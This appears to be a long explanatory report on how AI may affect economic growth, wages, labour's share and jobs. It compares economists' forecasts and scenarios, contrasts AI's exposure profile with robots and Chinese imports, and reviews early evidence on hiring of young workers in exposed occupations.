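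AI has improved faster than either side assumed in 2024, so Aghion and Bunel's inputs now look closer to what AI can do. But their forecast also requires firms to use AI on 30% of all tasks by value within ten years, and Acemoglu may still be right that adoption will be slower. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines his framework with a timetable based on how earlier technologies spread. It projects that AI will raise output by about 1.5% by 2035 and by roughly twice as much by 2055. So if adoption is slow, even fairly optimistic assumptions about AI lead to modest gains in the first decade.

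Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The experts, too, disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with a typical official medium-term forecast of 2.0%. That extra half a percentage point matches what Cowen proposed and is far more than Acemoglu predicted.

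### Three scenarios for 2030

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) extend the task model to wages, unemployment and the labour share. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, but they attach no probabilities to their scenarios and thank Acemoglu and Restrepo for comments. In the model, AI affects the tasks of workers in cognitive occupations (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) but not those of other workers. The unemployment rates for the second and third scenarios come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

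| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks done with AI | TFP gain | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 0.7% | +1.6% | almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | 3.1% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 30% | 13.4% | +32% | nearly 12% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, except that the gains arrive in six years instead of ten. The median answers in Anthropic's survey of 10,980 American adults were close to the substantial scenario, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that about 10% of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme one. All three scenarios depend on firms adopting AI. Korinek points out in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that even very capable AI will have no economic effect if it goes unused.

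In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while other workers earn 34% more because demand for their work rises. Workers' total income barely changes, and nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive 45% of an economy that is 32% larger, which equals about 59% of output without AI, compared with the 60% they would have received.

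The supply of capital largely determines this split, as it does in Acemoglu's model. In the substantial scenario, the average wage would rise by about 5.5% if investors supplied as much computing equipment as needed at an unchanged cost. Korinek and colleagues instead assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in what its owners can charge. The average wage then rises by only 1.9%, because owners collect much of the gain as higher returns. Over decades, capital should become more plentiful and wages should catch up.

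The scenarios leave out some things that could make the effects larger. They end in 2030 and assume no rapid progress in robotics, so construction workers and electricians are safe from automation in them. They also omit the jobs that would be lost if displaced workers cut their spending. In the scenarios, faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, because experiments still need physical work and discoveries take years to produce benefits. Korinek and colleagues think this probably understates the contribution of research, since their model omits some ways AI could speed up its own development.

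### If AI could do almost everything

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts an earlier version of Acemoglu's forecast, 0.71% over ten years, with a scenario in which GDP grows by 18% a year. The scenario comes from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Acemoglu's is a forecast for a particular decade, while Korinek and Suh's assumes that AGI arrives.

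Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power they require. As computers improve, machines take over increasingly complex tasks, while investors build more machines. Wages rise at first because labor becomes scarce relative to the growing stock of capital. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually approach it, too many people compete for too few remaining tasks, and wages collapse even though output is soaring. If there is no limit, and enough very complex work exists, wages can keep rising.

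Restrepo is more optimistic about wages, but not about labour's share. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), he assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to grow, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work, perhaps in hospitality or live performance. Output then grows in line with computing power, and the number of people working no longer affects its growth.

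A worker's pay in this economy depends on the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Suppose reproducing everything people do takes one unit of computing power, the economy has nine units, and each unit produces $10 trillion a year. Computing power then produces $90 trillion and workers earn $10 trillion, or 10% of the total. If computing power grows to 999 units, workers still earn $10 trillion, but that is only 0.1% of the total. Restrepo finds that workers as a whole need not be poorer than before AGI, because together they could still produce what they produced without it. But some could lose a great deal, particularly those whose skills turn out to take little computing power to reproduce.

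The models differ partly in how much equipment workers have before AGI. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with a large stock of machines that cannot run without them, which raises their pay until AGI removes that advantage. Workers in Restrepo's model start with little besides their own labour, so AGI can more easily leave them better off. Real workers are more like Korinek and Suh's, since they already use a great deal of equipment.

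Tasks that still need people, sometimes called weak links, make both the boom and the collapse less likely. Suppose AI does half of all tasks at no cost, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, as in the Anthropic scenarios. If the displaced workers stop working and everyone else carries on as before, output only doubles. If the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, output quadruples, and so does the average wage, because labour is the only input that still costs money. This is an enormous gain, but far from unlimited growth, and people receive all of it because the economy still needs their work.

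The example assumes that people can move between tasks and that AI costs nothing to run. If displaced office workers cannot become nurses or electricians, most of the benefit goes to people already in those jobs. If AI needs scarce chips and power, their owners get part of the benefit. In slides for the Bank of England, Korinek suggests that a human economy may continue alongside a fast-growing machine economy, with inputs such as "human touch" as its bottleneck. Whether this supports many people's wages depends on how much work customers insist that people do.

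Evidence so far favours the weak-links argument for the next several years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* says AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. Acemoglu's essay makes a similar point about hospitals, which need more radiologists than before despite repeated predictions that AI would replace them. The argument is less secure over a longer period, because developers have a strong incentive to automate whatever task is holding up the rest.

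### Can small gains come with large harm?

Critics often call Acemoglu a pessimist about AI. *The Economist* attacked him in August 2026. Knuchel (2026), in *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*, considers the attack harsh and thinks Acemoglu's opinions on AI and liberalism provoked it. The label combines a belief that AI will add little to output with a fear that it will hurt workers. Both views are defensible. The first was always a forecast for one decade, and he has conceded that it needs to rise. The second is conditional, since he told Cowen that he is "very optimistic about AI if AI goes in the right way". He argues in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that giving in to fear is the worst response.

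The two beliefs are harder to defend together, because an AI too weak to raise output much ought to be too weak to replace many people. The exception is so-so automation, in which AI would take over many tasks but save little on each. Suppose firms hand a quarter of all tasks to AI and save 10% of the labour cost on those tasks. If labour makes up 53.5% of the cost, TFP rises by only 1.3%, but workers lose tasks that had earned them 13% of national income.

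Acemoglu forecasts that AI will affect 4.6% of tasks, for which workers earn 2.5% of national income. He and Restrepo estimate that automation took over tasks worth about 11% of output between 1980 and 2016, or 3% a decade. By these estimates, AI resembles another decade of earlier automation, with the losses spread more evenly. That could still hurt particular groups badly, especially if other kinds of automation continue alongside it, but it would not cause a general collapse in pay.

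In the Anthropic model, the average wage can fall if every use of AI replaces a worker and no new tasks appear. If AI cuts the cost of each task by 26%, close to Acemoglu's figure, the average wage rises only if the capital stock grows by more than about 4.6% for each 1% rise in the return on capital. Korinek and colleagues assume 3%, so the average wage would fall, though by only about 0.6% if workers lost 4.6% of their tasks. If AI cuts the cost by 55%, the threshold drops to 1.1%, which is below the assumed 3%, so the average wage would rise.

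AI would therefore do large harm for small gains only if it were good enough to replace people widely but not good enough to save firms much money. Firms may buy such AI anyway, as shops did with self-checkout, and Acemoglu thinks developers encourage them to. In an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, quoted by the MIT Stone Center, he called marketing AI agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition". As AI improves, however, the savings should grow, making this combination less likely. The greater danger would then be that output grows rapidly but most of the increase goes to the owners of capital, as in Korinek's and Restrepo's models.

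### Who would receive the profits?

Acemoglu also fears that a few companies will keep most of what AI earns. In his June interview with Lichtenberg, he described the AI giants as "extractive" and their ownership as concentrated. Competition matters in the task model because it affects how much of the saving reaches customers. Suppose a worker does a task for $100 and AI can do it for $20. If several AI companies compete, the price falls towards $20 and customers save up to $80, which they can spend on other things that people make. If one company controls the technology, it can charge $95. The worker still loses the task, but customers save only $5 and the AI company makes $75 in profit. Its shareholders will probably spend less of that than customers would have.

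Cowen told Acemoglu that he saw little danger of this. Many large American companies already use free, open models, often Chinese ones, which by some accounts are only nine months behind the best proprietary models. Cowen expects the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity and antibiotics. Acemoglu agreed that this could happen, because developers can cheaply copy much of what a leading model does, but he put the chance that the makers of large models will not capture most of the profits at "probably 30 percent or so". He said he was making the number up, and Cowen asked why it wasn't 95%.

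Acemoglu answered that companies and investors are behaving as if the winner will take all. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic could never dominate the market, they would have less reason to compete so fiercely, and investors would not value them so highly. But high valuations reflect only what investors expect, and investors have often overestimated how long a new technology's pioneers would stay ahead. Cowen has the better evidence about competition between models, since businesses use capable open ones.

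Even so, users may not receive the gains. Acemoglu's 30% includes the possibility that profits go to chipmakers such as Nvidia or to the companies that sell applications, which may have fewer competitors than the model makers. He would prefer smaller models trained on high-quality data for particular fields, because he thinks they would spread power more widely. He sees more of them in China than in the United States.

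In his exchange with Gans, Acemoglu also doubts that competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, is enough to steer AI toward benefiting society. He wants democratic institutions to have a say, and would confine AI to uses known to be safe. Gans objects that such limits would let only a few experiment, which would concentrate power further. This is a serious objection to strict limits on use, because new companies would find it hardest to get permission, but it is a weaker objection to taxes or competition law.

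Competition between AI companies would not by itself protect labour's share of income. It lowers the price of AI, which helps workers as customers but also gives employers more reason to replace them. In Restrepo's model, no company has market power, yet almost all income eventually goes to whoever owns the computers.

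## How does AI differ from robots and imports in whom it displaces, where and how fast?

AI mainly affects people who work at computers. They have more education and higher pay than the factory workers whom robots and Chinese imports displaced, and they live almost everywhere. Most could probably change jobs more easily than a furniture maker could in 2005, but about six million Americans, mainly women in clerical work, would struggle to. The table's columns for robots and imports describe losses that happened, while the AI column mostly describes workers whose tasks AI could do.

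| | Industrial robots | Chinese imports | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work affected | Welding, assembly, machining, moving materials | Every job in a competing factory, including managers' | Writing, analysis, programming, record-keeping, answering customers |
| Education | Mostly no degree | Mostly a high-school diploma or less | Mostly a degree |
| Pay | Low and middle | Spread evenly across the range | Above average, except in clerical jobs |
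| Places | Car-making areas, above all in Michigan | Factory towns in the Midwest and South | Nearly everywhere |
| Speed | One more robot per thousand workers in 14 years | Chinese exports grew by 30% a year from 2001 to 2006 | Share of American workers using language models rose from 30% to 38% in a year |
| Finding similar work | Hard; most people left without work stopped looking | Hard; few moved away | Easier for most professionals, hard for many clerks |

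Like robots and unlike imports, AI takes over particular tasks and leaves the employer in business. But it is not limited to routine tasks, as earlier software was. A language model learns from examples, so it can draft a letter or assess a complaint without explicit rules. As a result, much office work can be automated for the first time.

The speeds are only loosely comparable, since using a chatbot for an hour a day is very different from losing a job to one. The export figure comes from a Fortune article (2026) about economists who liken AI to the China shock. The AI figure comes from a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, cited in Manning and Aguirre's *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026).

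### Measuring exposure

Exposure measures estimate how much of a job AI could affect. Most start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In the ratings by Eloundou and her colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the week on tasks that score 1, 40% on tasks that score 0.5, and the rest on tasks that score 0. The clerk's exposure is 60%.

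The score of 0.5 for tasks that need extra software is a convention. The clerk's exposure would be 80% if those tasks counted in full and 40% if they didn't count at all. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven newer AI models rate all 18,796 combinations of task and occupation in the database. After adjusting the new ratings to match real use of AI, they counted fewer exposed workers than under the 2023 ratings when tasks needing extra software scored 0.5, but more when those tasks scored zero.

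Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic measured which tasks people already do with Claude. They counted a task only if a language model could in theory speed it up and it appeared often enough in work-related use. They gave full weight to tasks that Claude did automatically and half weight to tasks in which it assisted a person. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75%. Thirty per cent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no coverage.

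Theoretical ratings can overstate AI's present reach, while usage data can understate it. Claude's records, for example, don't include a lawyer who relies on a specialist legal AI service instead. Claude's users are also far from typical of the workforce. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of respondents to a survey by Anthropic (2026), similar to their share of Claude's use, but only 4% of American workers.

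Neither kind of measure predicts job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combines five sources, and the bureau warns that its categories do not estimate how many workers AI will replace or distinguish automation from assistance. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the most exposed category, but the bureau expects customer service jobs to fall by 5% by 2035 and web development jobs to grow by nearly 4%, as TechInformed reports.

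Jobs can survive exposure because customers want to deal with a person, someone has to be accountable for mistakes, or lower prices increase sales. Forecasts of offshoring are a useful precedent. In the 2000s, the economist Alan Blinder estimated that about a quarter of American jobs could move abroad, but a decade later employment in most of them had grown healthily. The early evidence on AI is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among the youngest exposed workers, but SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, finds that unemployment has risen no faster among the most exposed workers than among the least.

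### Education, pay and sex

Exposure to AI, measured by actual use, rises steeply with education. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares 670 American occupations and finds average exposure of 12–13% in those that require at least a bachelor's degree, but below 1% in those that require little preparation. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than workers with no exposure. Of the most exposed quarter, 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group.

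The exposed group was also 16 percentage points more likely to be female, whereas robots reduced men's employment more than women's. Similarly, Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, reports that women in France hold nearly 63% of the 4.5 million jobs most exposed to generative AI, though they are just under half of all employees.

Workers exposed to AI are well paid on average, but they include a large group of poorly paid women. Cerquitelli (2026) finds in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* that among occupations dominated by men, exposure is concentrated in the better-paid ones, while among those dominated by women, it is similar at high and low pay. Adkins (2026) points out in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that American men without degrees often drive trucks or work in construction, while women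 with similar schooling are more likely to be secretaries, receptionists and customer service staff. Among workers without degrees, AI may therefore threaten women's jobs before men's.

### The case for another China shock

The comparison between AI and Chinese imports rests more on how the gains and losses are distributed than on which workers are affected. Cheap imports saved most Americans a little money but took away some people's livelihoods, and AI could do the same. If 100,000 insurance clerks lost jobs that paid $45,000 a year, they would lose a combined $4.5 billion a year. If insurers passed on the whole saving, each American would gain about $13 a year, which few people would notice.

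Economists also expected displaced factory workers to find new jobs quickly, but many did not. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* urges the United States to learn from that episode and train workers before the losses begin. Equitable Growth (2026), a research organisation, adds that some earlier programmes for displaced workers did not deliver what they promised. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might therefore get no better help than factory workers did.

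Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, told Fortune (2026) that he expects a "wired belt" to follow the Rust Belt. By his index, 9.3 million American jobs are vulnerable to AI, with a projected income loss of $200 billion, or $1.5 trillion in an extreme scenario. The total therefore depends heavily on how much labour AI replaces, which exposure does not measure.

### The case against

The fullest answer comes from *AI versus the China Shock*, by the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. It compares the 5% of workers most exposed to Chinese imports with several groups exposed to AI. The broadest AI group, about 27% of the workforce, consists of workers in occupations where AI could do at least half the tasks. Most of them have degrees, and 43% are in the top third of earners. Most workers in the China group had no more than a high-school diploma, and about a third were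 in the top third of earners.

These differences matter because the China shock hurt some exposed workers more than others. Over 16 years, low-paid factory workers in the most exposed industries lost earnings worth about 1.2 years of their original pay. The best-paid third lost almost nothing, largely because they left early for other firms and industries.

AI exposure is also spread much more evenly across the country. The ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average. If job losses are proportional to exposure, imports that eliminate 1% of jobs in the average zone eliminate 5.8% in the ten most exposed. AI would have to eliminate 4.8% of jobs in the average zone to reach 5.8% in its ten most exposed.

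A loss that large would be a national crisis rather than a local one. EIG argues that lower interest rates would then be more useful, since they can support spending across a country but cannot rescue a single town. They would do less for workers whose skills had become obsolete, because they cannot make those skills valuable again. Job losses could also vary more between places than you would expect from their exposure to AI, if firms close whole call centres instead of cutting a few jobs in every office.

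EIG concedes that AI could displace people faster than imports did, because a firm may only need to install a program. It also concedes that its broadest AI group is 5.7 times the size of the China group. It still considers rapid mass displacement unlikely, partly because replacing millions of workers would require data centres that take years to build. That is a fair reason to expect a delay, but it is less reassuring once the data centres exist.

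The evidence on whether educated people cope better with job loss is mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study by Breno Braga that found displaced graduates lost 20% of their pay, while high-school dropouts lost only 3%, because graduates had more training that was useful only to their old employer. They also cite a Swedish study that found education reduced the losses. Graduates may find new jobs faster but still take large pay cuts.

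Cheaper services could raise demand enough to protect some jobs. Democracy Journal gives the example of the American car industry, which grew from modest employment in the 1910s to hundreds of thousands of jobs by 1929 as cars became affordable. But demand would have to rise a lot. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for a legal service, labour makes up 60% of its cost, and AI costs almost nothing. The price falls by 30%, but sales must double to keep the same number of people employed. Each 1% fall in price would have to raise sales by almost 2%. That is plausible for legal advice, which many people cannot afford, but not for payroll processing, because a firm has little reason to run payroll more often when it gets cheaper.

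### Who could adapt least?

Manning and Aguirre estimated how well workers in 356 occupations would cope if they lost their jobs. Their index of adaptive capacity has four parts: workers' accessible savings, how well their skills transfer to other jobs, the density of their local labour market, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score. They gave the parts equal weight and ranked occupations from 0 to 100.

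Exposure to AI and capacity to adapt to displacement tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, but 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for Brookings by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reports that 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women.

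| Highly exposed occupation | Workers | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 60% | 100 |
| Web and digital interface designers | 111,000 | 68% | 100 |

The first three occupations account for about five million of the 6.1 million workers. Even these workers are not concentrated in a few regions. In 90% of the 927 towns and cities in the study, they make up 3.1% to 5.2% of workers. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming, where universities and governments employ many administrators. San Jose, at the centre of the technology industry, has only 2.9%.

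The index is a good guide to who would suffer from an isolated job loss. It is less reliable if AI affects many occupations at once, as Manning and Aguirre acknowledge. Web designers' skills transfer most easily to other computer work, which AI also threatens, so their score of 100 may be too high. The scores are also averages for whole occupations, so they don't distinguish a secretary with a paid-off mortgage and large savings from one with debts.

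### Simple tasks and expert tasks

Two equally exposed jobs can fare differently. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that pay depends on whether automation removes a job's simpler tasks or its more expert ones. They assume that each worker must be able to do all the tasks in a job that machines do not. If automation removes the simple tasks, workers spend more time on the difficult ones, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and their competition lowers pay.

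Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it in both jobs. The pay figures are hourly and adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

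Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with problems that require specialised knowledge. Their pay rose by 39%, while the number of jobs fell by nearly a third. Inventory clerks lost tasks that required more expertise, such as computing prices and checking them against official limits, and kept the counting, weighing and stacking. Their pay fell by 13%, while the number of jobs almost tripled.

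Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared. They judged how much expertise a task required by its vocabulary, since rare words specific to one field usually describe specialised work. The number of tasks had a separate effect, as occupations that lost tasks overall tended to lose jobs.

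Other causes probably contributed to both examples. Online shopping created many warehouse jobs, and accounting clerks' pay may have risen partly because the least qualified clerks left. Higher pay for the remaining clerks also doesn't help those who had to leave the occupation. The theory is therefore consistent with the results of Acemoglu and Restrepo, who track the pay of whole demographic groups, including people who lost their clerical jobs and took worse ones.

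The theory also explains why exposure is a poor guide to pay. An exposure score doesn't distinguish between AI taking over a job's easier tasks and its harder ones. If AI answers simple customer calls and leaves the difficult complaints to people, call centres may employ fewer but better-paid staff. If it translates whole documents and leaves people to correct them, translation may become easier to enter and pay less.

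### Does AI reach manual work?

Most measures of exposure to AI cover only language models, so they are of little use for judging AI's effect on manual work. Mouchel and colleagues, for example, asked what an AI system could do without sensors or moving parts. A mechanic's low score means only that a chatbot cannot replace a gearbox, and leaves open whether a robot someday will.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of AI taking over a manual job. Waymo, a sister company of Google, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. If a full-time driver gives about 100 rides a week, Waymo does the work of 4,000 drivers. Even with ten times as many rides, it would replace only about 0.3% of American workers in transport and material moving, though taxi drivers in the cities it serves could lose a great deal.

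Taxi driving had lost its most expert task before driverless cars arrived. Thompson told MIT Sloan that satellite navigation replaced drivers' knowledge of local streets, which lowered their pay and brought many more people into the job. Driverless cars also take over the driving, leaving little work for the newcomers.

Robots that can do varied physical work are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Factories installed 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Each robot also has to be built, delivered and maintained, so robots should spread through manual work more slowly than software spreads through offices.

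AI could affect manual workers sooner in other ways. Displaced clerks may look for work in care, shops or warehouses, where they would compete with people AI has not directly affected. AI could also make ordinary industrial robots cheaper to use, because most of their cost comes from paying specialists to set them up and maintain them. If AI did much of the programming, smaller factories could afford robots, and the workers they displaced would again be machinists, welders and assemblers.

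## What has AI done to employment and pay so far?

Four years after the release of ChatGPT, there is no clear sign that AI has reduced total employment or average pay. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind other workers in employment, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. AI probably explains part of this gap, but economists disagree about how much, and about whether the gap is as large nationally as in the best-known study.

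### Fewer openings for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses records from the payroll company ADP to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of American firms. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. In the August 2026 revision, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the more exposed groups therefore fell by 19% relative to the less exposed groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

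The 16% fall in an earlier version came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm. On the current measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has grown by four points in less than a year. The firm-adjusted estimates still show a fall, but they now depend more on the exact method.

Employers created the gap by hiring fewer people, not by dismissing more. Young workers in the most exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, by at least as much as those in the least exposed jobs. Robots and imports mostly hurt people who already had a job, whereas AI seems to have started by hurting people looking for their first one. These job seekers have no wage premium to lose, but they may miss the training that would have led to better jobs.

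The losses also depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from Claude to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task from those in which it mostly assists a person. One standard deviation more automation was associated with about 10% lower employment among the youngest workers, while assistance had no clear effect on their employment. This is the best evidence that AI itself is involved, because high interest rates or lingering effects of the pandemic would not obviously reduce employment more in the occupations that people automate with Claude.

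Base pay has barely diverged. Employers rarely cut wages quickly, and the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. AI may also be removing simple tasks from some jobs and expert tasks from others, which in Autor and Thompson's theory would push pay in opposite directions.

### Is something else to blame?

Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think the payroll pattern is not an early effect of AI. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports their finding that job adverts in exposed occupations were already falling faster than in others earlier in 2022. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that interest rates affect employment overall but do not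 explain why beginners lost so much more.

The August revision supports the reply. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and the figure is the same after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The gap also kept widening after rates came down. But the sensitivity measure relies on data from before 2020 and mainly captures industries that make goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases hurt software firms and other office employers.

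Exposed occupations also did unusually well early in the pandemic. By mid-2020, their young workforce had grown by about 13 points relative to that of the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was over by late 2022. The other 17 took the young workforce below its relative level in 2018–19, so a correction after the pandemic cannot fully explain the fall.

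Remote work may have made employers less willing to hire people who need training. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online profiles and job adverts, find that remote work explains much of the apparent effect of AI. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work lowers the estimate only from 18 points to 15, even with Lambert and Schindler's own measure. The two teams use different data and measure seniority differently, and neither has shown that its data are better.

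Education matters more, and the estimate halves to 9 points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjust for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A general slump in graduate hiring, or weaker skills among people who studied during the pandemic, could produce this result. AI could too, if it is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But neither a graduate slump nor pandemic schooling readily explains why, in occupations with few graduates, young people's employment also fell in exposed jobs and rose in others.

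A general hiring slowdown could also hurt young people entering occupations exposed to AI. American employers added only 29,000 jobs in September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). When firms neither hire nor fire, people without a job suffer most. These include new graduates, whom many exposed occupations recruit straight from university at about 22.

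### Does the gap exist nationally?

The firms in the ADP payroll sample are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13 points in the payroll data but by 2 in the survey, a gap within the survey's margin of error.

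The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial firms, 23 points in one and 21 in the other. Their results differ for education, health care and public administration, where young people's employment in exposed jobs grew strongly in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explains some of the difference. Young people may also have found office work at hospitals, schools and small firms outside the ADP sample. The 19% figure is therefore good evidence about large private employers but a poor estimate for the whole country.

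A relative gap also doesn't show how many jobs were lost. Suppose 200 young people work, half of them in exposed occupations. If employers hire ten fewer for exposed jobs and all ten find other work, 90 people work in exposed jobs and 110 in other jobs. Exposed employment is then 18% lower than other employment, though all 200 people still have work. In the payroll data, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew, so other jobs absorbed much, but not all, of the loss. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar warning about a monthly government survey, in which young people's employment in exposed jobs fell by about an eighth in relative terms but hardly changed in absolute numbers.

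Even a real loss of this size would be hard to see in national totals. The more exposed jobs made up 57% of young people's employment in the payroll data, and young people were less than a tenth of the sample. If AI caused the entire gap and nobody found other work, it would have eliminated a little over 1% of all jobs.

### The view from national statistics

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations changes. Its measure is roughly the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the earlier mix. If clerks fall from 12% of workers to 10% and nurses rise from 5% to 7%, the measure is 2%. The first results, covering 33 months, showed a broadly stable mix, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that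 by June 2026 the mix had changed slightly faster than after the arrival of office computers and the internet, but in a similar pattern. The October update still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

Yale's results are strong evidence against mass displacement, but we can't infer much from them about beginners, because an occupation can keep its share of employment even if its youngest workers lose jobs.

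Research on people looking for work is less reassuring. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but aren't losing jobs any faster. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) finds the same slowdown among people with stable work histories, so it isn't limited to beginners. Because few such people are unemployed at any time, their total employment can hold up even when those looking for work have trouble finding it. *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) shows that less exposed workers account for about half of the national fall in job-finding since mid-2023, so AI can't be the main reason Americans are taking longer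 to find work.

These results conflict with Yale's and with SIEPR's finding that unemployment has risen no faster among exposed workers. The studies use different periods and exposure measures, and the effects are small enough that these differences could change the results. American statistics also classify unemployed people by their last job, so comparisons between occupations leave out graduates who have never worked, and with them many of the people whom AI may affect most.

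Layoffs may be starting to contribute. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, track unemployment benefit claims, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their evidence of more layoffs among graduates exposed to AI as suggestive. Benefit claims have the opposite weakness to payroll data, because people who have never had a job usually cannot claim.

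### Two studies of new graduates

Two studies from September 2026 appear to contradict each other. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined unemployment among 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree. They focused on the summer, when new graduates start looking for work and the rate is usually almost two percentage points higher. The rate did not jump in summer 2026 compared with previous summers, or with the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't searching made little difference to the trend.

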